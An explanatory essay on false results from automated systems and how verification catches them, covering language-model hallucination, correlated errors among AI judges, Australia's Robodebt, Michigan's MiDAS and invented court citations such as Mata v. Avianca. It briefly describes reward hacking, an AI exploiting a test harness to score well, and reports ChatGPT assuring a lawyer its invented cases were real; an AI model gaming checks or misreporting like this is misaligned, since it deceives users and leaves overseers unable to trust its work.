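# False results from unchecked automated systems, and how verification catches them

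## What counts as a false result, and what a check can do

A false result is a claim that someone presents as established although it is untrue or the evidence offered for it does not support it. False results existed long before computers, but automation produces them faster. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) can write a legal brief or a scientific paper in minutes, and a robotic laboratory can run experiments through the night, but checking has often not become any faster. The documented failures include welfare debts that nobody owed, court cases that never took place, experiments that did not give the reported result and proofs that did not prove anything.

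Verification means testing a claim against something other than the output of the system that made it. The checker is the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects the claim. A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong claim, and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. Both rates matter, because a checker that rejected everything would make no false acceptances but would be useless.

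### Error, fabrication and fraud

A technician who misreads a thermometer and writes down 21 degrees instead of 27 has made an error. If the technician writes down 21 degrees without looking at the thermometer, the false result is a fabrication, because it isn't based on a reading. For federally funded health research in the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 93.103 Research misconduct* (2020) defines fabrication in much the same way, as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Language models can also produce fabrications. One common form is the hallucinated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist.

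Fraud is deception for gain by a person or organisation that knew the claim was false, or did not care whether it was. Identifying it therefore requires facts about the people involved, not just the false claim. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the *Fraud Act 2006* makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending a gain for someone or a loss for someone else. The gain or loss need not happen, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on the Act, because the offence lies in the defendant's conduct. The Act also covers a person who submits a false statement to a machine. When a machine produces the false statement, establishing fraud still requires finding out who knew what, and what they did about it.

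Under the current US research rules in eCFR's *Title 42* (2026), a finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice and proof by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). The person must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) adds that showing a researcher should have taken more care is not enough, unless the researcher knew of the risk in the particular circumstances.

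If a scientist lets a chatbot draft a reference list and three of the references don't exist, those references are fabrications whatever the scientist was thinking. It is hard to call the conduct reckless under this definition if the scientist had no idea that chatbots invent sources, but the case for recklessness is much stronger if a colleague had warned about this and the scientist submitted the list without reading it.

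Investigators rarely get a confession, so they look at circumstances. Under the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), they may ask whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether it happened once or forms a pattern, whether most of the errors favour the researcher's hypothesis, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct the data. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, records that academic publishers broadly agree that a language model cannot be held accountable for its statements, and that the author who chooses to use the text is responsible for it.

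### Why language models produce plausible falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute language models' false answers to both stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit a model to patterns in a large body of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern, so a birthday that appears only once in the text gives the model almost nothing to generalise from. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the errors: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could correct this by rewarding the answer "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of a point and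 a blank has none, so guessing gives a higher expected score. Asked three times for Kalai's own birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, one leading open model of 2025 output three different dates, all wrong. Newer models can do much better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the lowest "hallucination rate" is now 4%, meaning wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The model with the most correct answers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, still fails to answer about a fifth of the questions correctly.

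### Kinds of check, from weakest to strongest

The simplest check is to ask the same system again. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected cases in which two early chatbot models gave a wrong answer and then supported it with another false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Another check is to look for contradictions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave a model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, which can be detected without doing any arithmetic. Because these checks use no outside information, they miss mistakes that the system makes every time, such as consistently getting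 the comparison backwards.

An expert reader can use outside knowledge to notice a step that doesn't follow or a measurement that makes no physical sense. But a reader with no access to the underlying work is mostly judging plausibility, and language models are good at producing plausible text. Readers also have limited time. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on reputation instead, using papers by people they know or from journals they trust.

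Looking up a source takes less skill than expert reading, and for some claims it is a much stronger check. A clerk with access to court records can determine whether a court issued a cited judgment, however well the brief is written. Unless the checker also reads the source, though, the lookup establishes only that it exists, and a real paper may contain nothing like the claim attributed to it.

Re-running the same code on the same data shows whether it produces the reported number. This catches invented numbers but not bugs, because the re-run repeats them. It also misses flaws in the test harness, the code that runs a program, compares its output with a reference answer and measures its speed. Such flaws matter more when testing an AI system that optimises for a score, since it may score well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

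In an independent replication, other people start over with their own code, samples or instruments. A bug in the original software or a badly calibrated instrument does not affect the new result, so agreement is much stronger evidence that the original result is right. Replication is slow and expensive, though, and when it fails, people often argue about whose set-up was at fault.

Mathematics has a stricter check, the proof assistant. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks mechanically whether each step is valid. A passing proof establishes only the theorem as written in Lean, so someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the one in the paper and whether it was worth proving. Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in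 the Simons Foundation article.

This ranking is loose, and it depends on the claim. No proof assistant can establish whether a person owes a debt.

### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

Verification is practical largely because checking a result often takes far less work than producing it. For example, trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) to find a factor of 8,051 takes twenty-three attempts, ending with 83, while checking that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication.

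The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens as the numbers grow. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that on September 3, 2026 Eric Lu announced on X that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two large primes. Any laptop can multiply two such primes in a tiny fraction of a second, and nobody doing so has to know or trust Lu. Sixteen days later an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor the slightly larger RSA-896, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). RSA-2048, a number of the size that current encryption standards use, was still unfactored on December 1. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring it with the best known classical method would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring the record number. If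 someone did find its two factors, checking them would still take an instant. Multiplication confirms the factors but not how Lu found them, so Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, had to ask separately whether pencil and paper had been enough.

A Sudoku solution is also easier to check than to find, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to explain the P versus NP problem. The problem, which has been open for 55 years, asks roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose solution it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, which would mean that some puzzles can never be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

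Formal proof can further reduce how much people have to check. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a Lean proof of a theorem about how fast a computer can factor numbers. A reader has to check only the 13-line statement of the theorem, while the machine checks about 35,000 lines of proof. Rousseau built on results less than a day old, for which no human-readable explanation yet existed. A careful reader could have good grounds to believe the proof was correct before anybody had explained why it works.

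A claim can be checked quickly only if it comes with something easy to test, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid. The claim that a puzzle has *only one* solution comes with nothing like that, so a checker may have to repeat much of the search. Experimental results are usually even harder to check. To confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure, somebody has to run another trial.

Kalai and colleagues argue that generating valid statements is in a sense harder than judging whether a statement is valid, because it implicitly involves ruling out the invalid ones. But a system that does not have to be right can produce text with almost no effort, while an expert may need an afternoon to find the flaw in it. Checking then takes more work than generating, and that work falls to whoever receives the claims.

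### What a passed check is worth

How far to believe a claim that has passed a check depends on the checker, and also on what was going into the check. Let *p* be the share of claims that are true, *s* the share of true claims that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of false claims that it accepts. True and accepted claims then make up *ps* of the total, and false but accepted ones make up (1 − *p*)*f*. So the share of accepted claims that is true is

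*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a system produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and the checker accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. It then accepts 95 true claims and 45 false ones, so 32% of the accepted claims are false. This share is high, even though the checker is right 95% of the time on both true and false claims, because the system produced nine times as many false claims as true ones.

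Changing one thing at a time shows which numbers matter:

| Change to the example | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share of accepted claims that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Half of all claims are true | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Only 1% of claims are true | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Checker accepts every true claim | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| Checker accepts 1% of false claims | 95 | 9 | 91% |

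With mostly false claims coming in, almost everything rides on *f*. Eliminating false rejections barely moves the result.

The other way to cut false acceptances is to have a second checker of the same quality check the 140 claims that passed. If its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, about 90 of the 95 true claims pass again, but only about 2 of the 45 false ones. The share of true claims rises to about 98%, though five more true claims are lost. If the second checker instead repeats the first one's mistakes, all 45 false claims pass again and the share stays at 68%, even though the claims have now passed two checks.

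An independent check is one whose errors do not have the same causes as the errors of the system, or of the other checks. Real pairs of checkers usually fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition, and Gorbett and colleagues give the formula for the cases in between. If two checkers accept shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 for unrelated), then the share of false claims that both accept is

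*f*₁*f*₂ + ρ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) *f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

Two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong on 0.5% of claims if their errors are unrelated, and on as many as 5% if their errors overlap completely. Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 language models judging the same claims, and it averaged about 0.25 for the models' written verdicts. In the example above, with a correlation of that size on the false claims, about 13 of them would pass both checkers instead of 2. About 87% of accepted claims would then be true, instead of 98%.

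Shared errors are a problem for the popular practice of having one AI model check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided, even across companies. Models used as judges marked wrong answers as right when they made the same mistake themselves. Choosing a checker from a different model family seems to help only a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests on the models' internal activations, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's (2026) finding that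 a panel of nine leading AI judges provides about two votes' worth of independent information.

The evidence on whether automated graders make the same errors is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models from different companies as graders of complex tasks and found that their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. That is encouraging, but the errors may still not be independent. Two graders who each err independently on a tenth of the items would share only about 5% of their combined errors, so an overlap of 16% could still be well above chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of automated judge and found that the two types were wrong in many of the same places. A lookup in a court's records or a fresh measurement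 looks like a safer second check than another model's opinion, because its failures have little to do with how models are trained.

When a claim has supposedly passed a check, it makes sense to ask three questions. What did the check cover (the factors or the story of how they were found, a source's existence or its contents)? Who or what did the checking, and could it have made the same mistake as the system that produced the claim? Did the checker compare the claim with anything besides the system's own output, and if so, what?

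## Robodebt: automated welfare debts issued without a check

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink program, compared the earnings recipients had reported to it with those employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office. If the two differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the department demanded money. The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first class-action settlement. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

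The scheme needed no machine learning to go wrong. Its central error was a division.

### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone with irregular work may qualify for a full payment in one fortnight and much less in the next, so recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office's figures gave only the total that an employer had paid over a period of employment, which could be a whole year. To compare that total with the fortnightly reports, the system divided it equally among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging.

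Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. If the tax record covers the whole year, averaging spreads her A$19,500 in earnings across all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$750 in each fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), she seems to have been overpaid A$325 a fortnight, or A$4,225 in total, although she owes nothing. Averaging also makes her income look too low while she was working, but this doesn't reduce the false debt because she wasn't claiming benefits then.

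Deanna Amato worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The department averaged her wages over the whole year, which produced a debt of A$2,754, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). It sent its letters to her old address, added a penalty when she didn't reply, and took her tax refund before she knew about the debt.

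Averaging is reliably correct only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and very few benefit recipients do. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, and summarised his results on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year, compared with around 5% on the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. More than 80% of people with variable incomes had periods when they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

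### Who had to do the checking

Centrelink had been using tax data to look for overpayments for years. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes the older process, based on an investigation Glenn led as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Data matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked riskiest. They could use legal powers to get wage information directly from employers.

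For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 interventions, almost forty times as many. It saved much of the labour by no longer asking employers. A computer sent the recipient a letter about the discrepancy, and the recipient had to confirm or correct the figures, sometimes with payslips from a job that had ended years before. The records under review went back to 2010–11. If the recipient sent nothing, or not enough, the system filled the gaps with averaged income and issued a debt. The Commonwealth could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts.

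The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes the Ombudsman as saying that the project had moved "complex fact finding and data entry functions" from the department to the individual. A recipient's payslips could have provided an independent check on the tax-office average, but the check took place only if the recipient received the letter, understood it and still had the payslips. If the recipient didn't reply, the system treated the debt as confirmed. Many people who complained to the Ombudsman hadn't realised that the department would average their income if they didn't enter it fortnight by fortnight. The early letters also left out the phone number of the team handling the reviews.

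Murphy thought the Commonwealth should have made sure that each debt had a proper legal basis before demanding payment. It had far more resources and information than the people it was pursuing, many of whom were poorly placed to contest a debt.

### Warnings from lawyers, tribunals and the Ombudsman

The legal problem was on record before the scheme began. In late 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law was based on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with it. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving the latest settlement, quotes the Royal Commission's account of what happened next. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would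 need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

Recipients could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging in about 29 decisions up to the end of May 2017. The government didn't change the formula or appeal to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone.

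Glenn's investigation was the closest thing to an outside audit, and it mostly reassured the government. He recommended clearer letters, more help for recipients and a full evaluation before any expansion, but he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services). That is a low standard, because the A$750 in the example above is also accurate if all anyone knows is the annual total. The important question was whether an annual total could show what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight.

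The Ombudsman also relied on information from the officials he was investigating. The Royal Commission found that they gave his office the 2014 legal advice but falsely claimed it concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled him.

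### The Amato case and the settlements

Amato's lawyers brought her case to the Federal Court as a test of the whole method. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data "cannot, without more, support a conclusion" that someone had been overpaid, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In November the department told staff to stop raising debts on averaging alone, in an email quoted in Information Age's *court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019). About a week later, on November 27, the government consented to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid, so the court never had to decide the question in a contested hearing.

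In May 2020 the government promised to refund everything it had collected on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and from July it reduced unpaid debts of this kind to zero. The class action added A$112 million in 2021. At that time Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and he recalled the saying that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

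Thousands of documents became public through the Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). She also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice about legislation had changed.

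Two class members used the new documents to seek an appeal against the 2021 settlement, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it. The government settled again. On June 23, 2026, Beach approved payments of up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Of the new amount, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. Beach thought the case against the officials was stronger from 2017 onward, when the problems had become well known, but the case was settled without a trial to test it.

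SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is about the sum of the two settlements and all the cancelled debts, so it seems to include money the government never collected. Refunds and settlements alone come to roughly A$1.4 billion. The government had expected the 2015 budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

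The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It didn't refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because key admissions from its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial.

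Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would make this kind of failure easier to catch. Agencies would have to attach legal advice to budget proposals and write down the assumptions behind their savings estimates. Government services that automate decisions would explain the process in plain language and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

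### What a sample of payslips would have shown

According to Glenn's report, the department ran a two-stage pilot in 2015, had staff apply the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, and began a limited release of 1,000 cases in July 2016. Trials like these can show whether the letters go out and how many people respond, but they reveal wrong debts only if somebody compares the debts with what people earned.

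That comparison would have taken little work. The department could have drawn a random sample of discrepancies, used its existing powers to get fortnightly wages from the employers, and calculated each debt twice, once from the wages and once from the average. Even on the most favourable of Whiteford's figures, only about 10% of recipients with earnings had stable incomes. If the same was true of people with discrepancies, the chance that five chosen at random would all have had steady earnings was one in 100,000. People with discrepancies may have differed somewhat from recipients in general, but it is hard to see how they could have differed enough to hide the problem.

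Checking five files would have shown that the assumption of even income was wrong, but not how often it produced false debts, since an uneven income doesn't always produce one. A sample of about 400 would have been enough to estimate the share of false debts to within roughly five percentage points. Those 400 files would have been 2% of the number that officers were already investigating by hand every year. Checking payslips would not have settled whether averaging was legal, a question the lawyers had already raised.

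### What the defenders said

In early 2017 the responsible minister insisted that "the system is working well", a remark the opposition's Linda Burney quoted against him in Pro Bono Australia (2017). Other defences were more specific and partly valid.

Automated matching does find real overpayments. Of the roughly 648,000 people in the original class action, about 202,000 were ineligible for money under the 2021 settlement because their debts were not based on averaging. Officials had calculated most of these debts from payslips, bank statements and other information the recipients supplied. Matching is a reasonable way to choose which files to examine, and officers could not have examined 300,000 discrepancies a year by hand.

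In about a fifth of the cases where the department had contact with the recipient, it raised no debt. Some critics called this a "20% error rate", treating it as the share of debts that were wrong. Glenn objected that the older manual process had produced a similar figure. He was right that it wasn't an error rate, since the first letter asked for information and did not demand money. But the figure doesn't show that the debts were accurate either, because it leaves out the people who never replied. Their debts were probably the least reliable, since they were based on averaging alone.

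In court the Commonwealth argued that some recipients really had been overpaid, even though it had calculated their debts by an invalid method. This was true, and the 2026 settlement has a separate category for people whose debts, when recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the Commonwealth had taken from them. Averaging could also make a debt too small. Some of the 433,000 people therefore did owe money, but their debts as issued were still false results, because averaged income could not establish a debt.

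### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits, a more serious accusation than owing a debt. When a claimant's record disagreed with an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. A claimant who didn't answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud that no employee had reviewed. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment. MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a longer period.

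A mismatch between two records can't show that a claimant knew a statement was false. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made by the computer alone and reversed 20,965 of them, about 93%. The reversals concerned fraud, so some of those claimants may still have been overpaid. With an error rate that high, reviewing a few dozen cases in 2013 would have been enough to stop the system.

The claimants sued, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek money from the state for violations of due process, which requires fair notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property. In October, the state agreed to settle for US$20 million.

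## Invented cases in court filings

Robodebt's false debts lasted for years partly because the people who received them could not easily contest them. In a lawsuit, each side usually has a lawyer whose job includes looking for faults in the other side's filings. In March 2023, such checking exposed a new kind of false result, court decisions that a chatbot had made up.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had filed it too late. His lawyers' response cited several decisions that supported his case, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a supposed 2019 federal appeals court ruling that ChatGPT had invented.

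*Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order of June 2023, describes how the invented cases reached him. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the filing but could not practise in Castel's court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for "flow" and grammar but looked up none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cited cases and that the few they could find did not support the filing's arguments. Castel also searched, could not find several of the cases, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

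A reader needed little legal skill to see that something was wrong with Varghese. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, but that page is part of a different case. The appeals court's clerk confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010.

Schwartz had searched for Varghese himself and found nothing. He assumed the case was unpublished or hard to obtain, and testified that "I just never thought it could be made up." He also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were all real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. His failed search was much better evidence than this reply, which came from the same system that had produced the cases.

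The lawyers then filed excerpts of the supposed decisions. The Varghese text starts with a lawsuit over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done when Avianca raised the problem. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

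Mata was the first case of this kind to become widely known, but another court had dealt with one eight days earlier. In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a man representing himself had filed several fake citations, and the court suspected AI had generated them (eDiscovery Today, 2025).

Castel attached the fake Varghese opinion to his order as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text and linked its citations to other fake cases. For a few days, the invented opinion was in the databases that lawyers use to check whether cases are real. Both companies then replaced the text with an image, and they now put warnings on real decisions that discuss invented ones.

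### How many cases, and who files them

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025. His public database listed 2,184 of them by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 as of late November.

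Charlotin's database covers decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material hallucinated by AI, plus a few in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. Most involve invented cases, though he also records false quotations and misdescribed rulings. A filing reaches the database only if someone noticed the problem and a judge then wrote about it in more than a passing remark, so a brief withdrawn before the judge addressed it would be missing. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, from January 2026, the court gave a warning without determining whether the brief contained any invented material, and Charlotin's checking software then found at least two examples.

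His coverage is also best for the US, where court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had reached 100 British cases by October, but it also includes suspected cases, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Some of the fall may be due to delay, since he can add a decision long after the court issues it. Even so, the fall doesn't fit well with *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), in which three Princeton researchers argued in June that the problem was growing steadily and would not correct itself.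 Their chart of filings shows a running total, which cannot fall even if the number of new cases does.

People representing themselves accounted for about 60% of the American cases as of June 2026, according to the UNC Law Library. They often have no access to a commercial database and may not know that chatbots invent cases.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn, gives the most detailed breakdown of the lawyers involved, covering 114 American cases decided up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices in those cases, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. Small firms dominate the American profession, so these shares don't show whether small-firm lawyers are more likely than others to file invented cases. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and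 the defence in 31%. Only 34 of the 114 decisions identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, and Westlaw's AI tools in six.

### What catching them costs

Opposing lawyers have a good reason to look up the cases cited against them, because finding that a case doesn't exist or was misdescribed in the brief can decide the motion. They usually have a database to search, and the judge, who has to rule on the argument, may search as well. People who read scientific references rarely have as much at stake as opposing lawyers do.

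Catching an invented case can take longer than confirming a real one. A real case normally turns up on the first search, but someone looking for an invented one may try other databases and spellings before concluding that it doesn't exist. The court then has to decide how to respond. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes how New York magistrate judge Lee Dunst found five invented cases in one motion. He had to survey the law on misconduct involving AI when he should have been "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". A judge in Laredo, Texas, whose court is one of the country's busiest, complained that there were "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations.

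Opponents can sometimes recover their costs. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, Bloomberg Government reports. A New York federal judge ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his fake citations, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A self-represented litigant with little money probably could not pay such a sum.

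The protection also depends on a capable opponent. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge and the court's clerks have to do the checking. Judges make the same mistake, and no opposing side reads a ruling before it takes effect. Bloomberg Government notes that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings.

### Sanctions and verification rules

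In April 2025 Dunst put the usual range of sanctions at $1,500 to $5,000. Some judges have since imposed much harsher sanctions. In December 2025 a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, partly because he had not been "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic". A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

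Charlotin's entries for two weeks of January 2026 cover 50 decisions. Courts gave a warning in 21 of them and ordered somebody to pay money in only five. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the judge imposed no sanction because the invented citation had come from Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, and the lawyer's reliance on it was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

Because fines and warnings come after the damage, some courts have started telling filers in advance what they must check. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in case SC2026-0673. Under the new requirement, filers must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by the UNC Law Library. Lawyers in federal court already had a similar duty under the long-standing rule that Castel relied on, which makes them responsible for the accuracy of their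 filings.

Lawyers can certify that they have checked a filing without doing so. LoDuca signed his document under penalty of perjury without looking up a single case, and Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers will certify that they understand the risk and then file invented cases anyway. Still, the rule should make it harder to plead ignorance, and people who have never heard of Mata can learn of their duty from it.

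Self-represented litigants also need somewhere to check cases. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues contrast the US with Canada, where a free public database covers all jurisdictions and a tribunal could reasonably say that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". They suggest that American courts open up their records, explain the risk in their guides for people without lawyers, and consider screening filings automatically as they arrive.

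### Tools that search real documents

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search a database of real documents and then use a language model to write an answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some vendors advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested that claim by putting about 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 for comparison. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support the answer.

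The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still did so in 17% to 33% of answers. These figures include misreadings of real cases as well as invented ones, so they don't measure how often the tools invented cases. The tests date from 2024 and are weak evidence of how the same products perform now.

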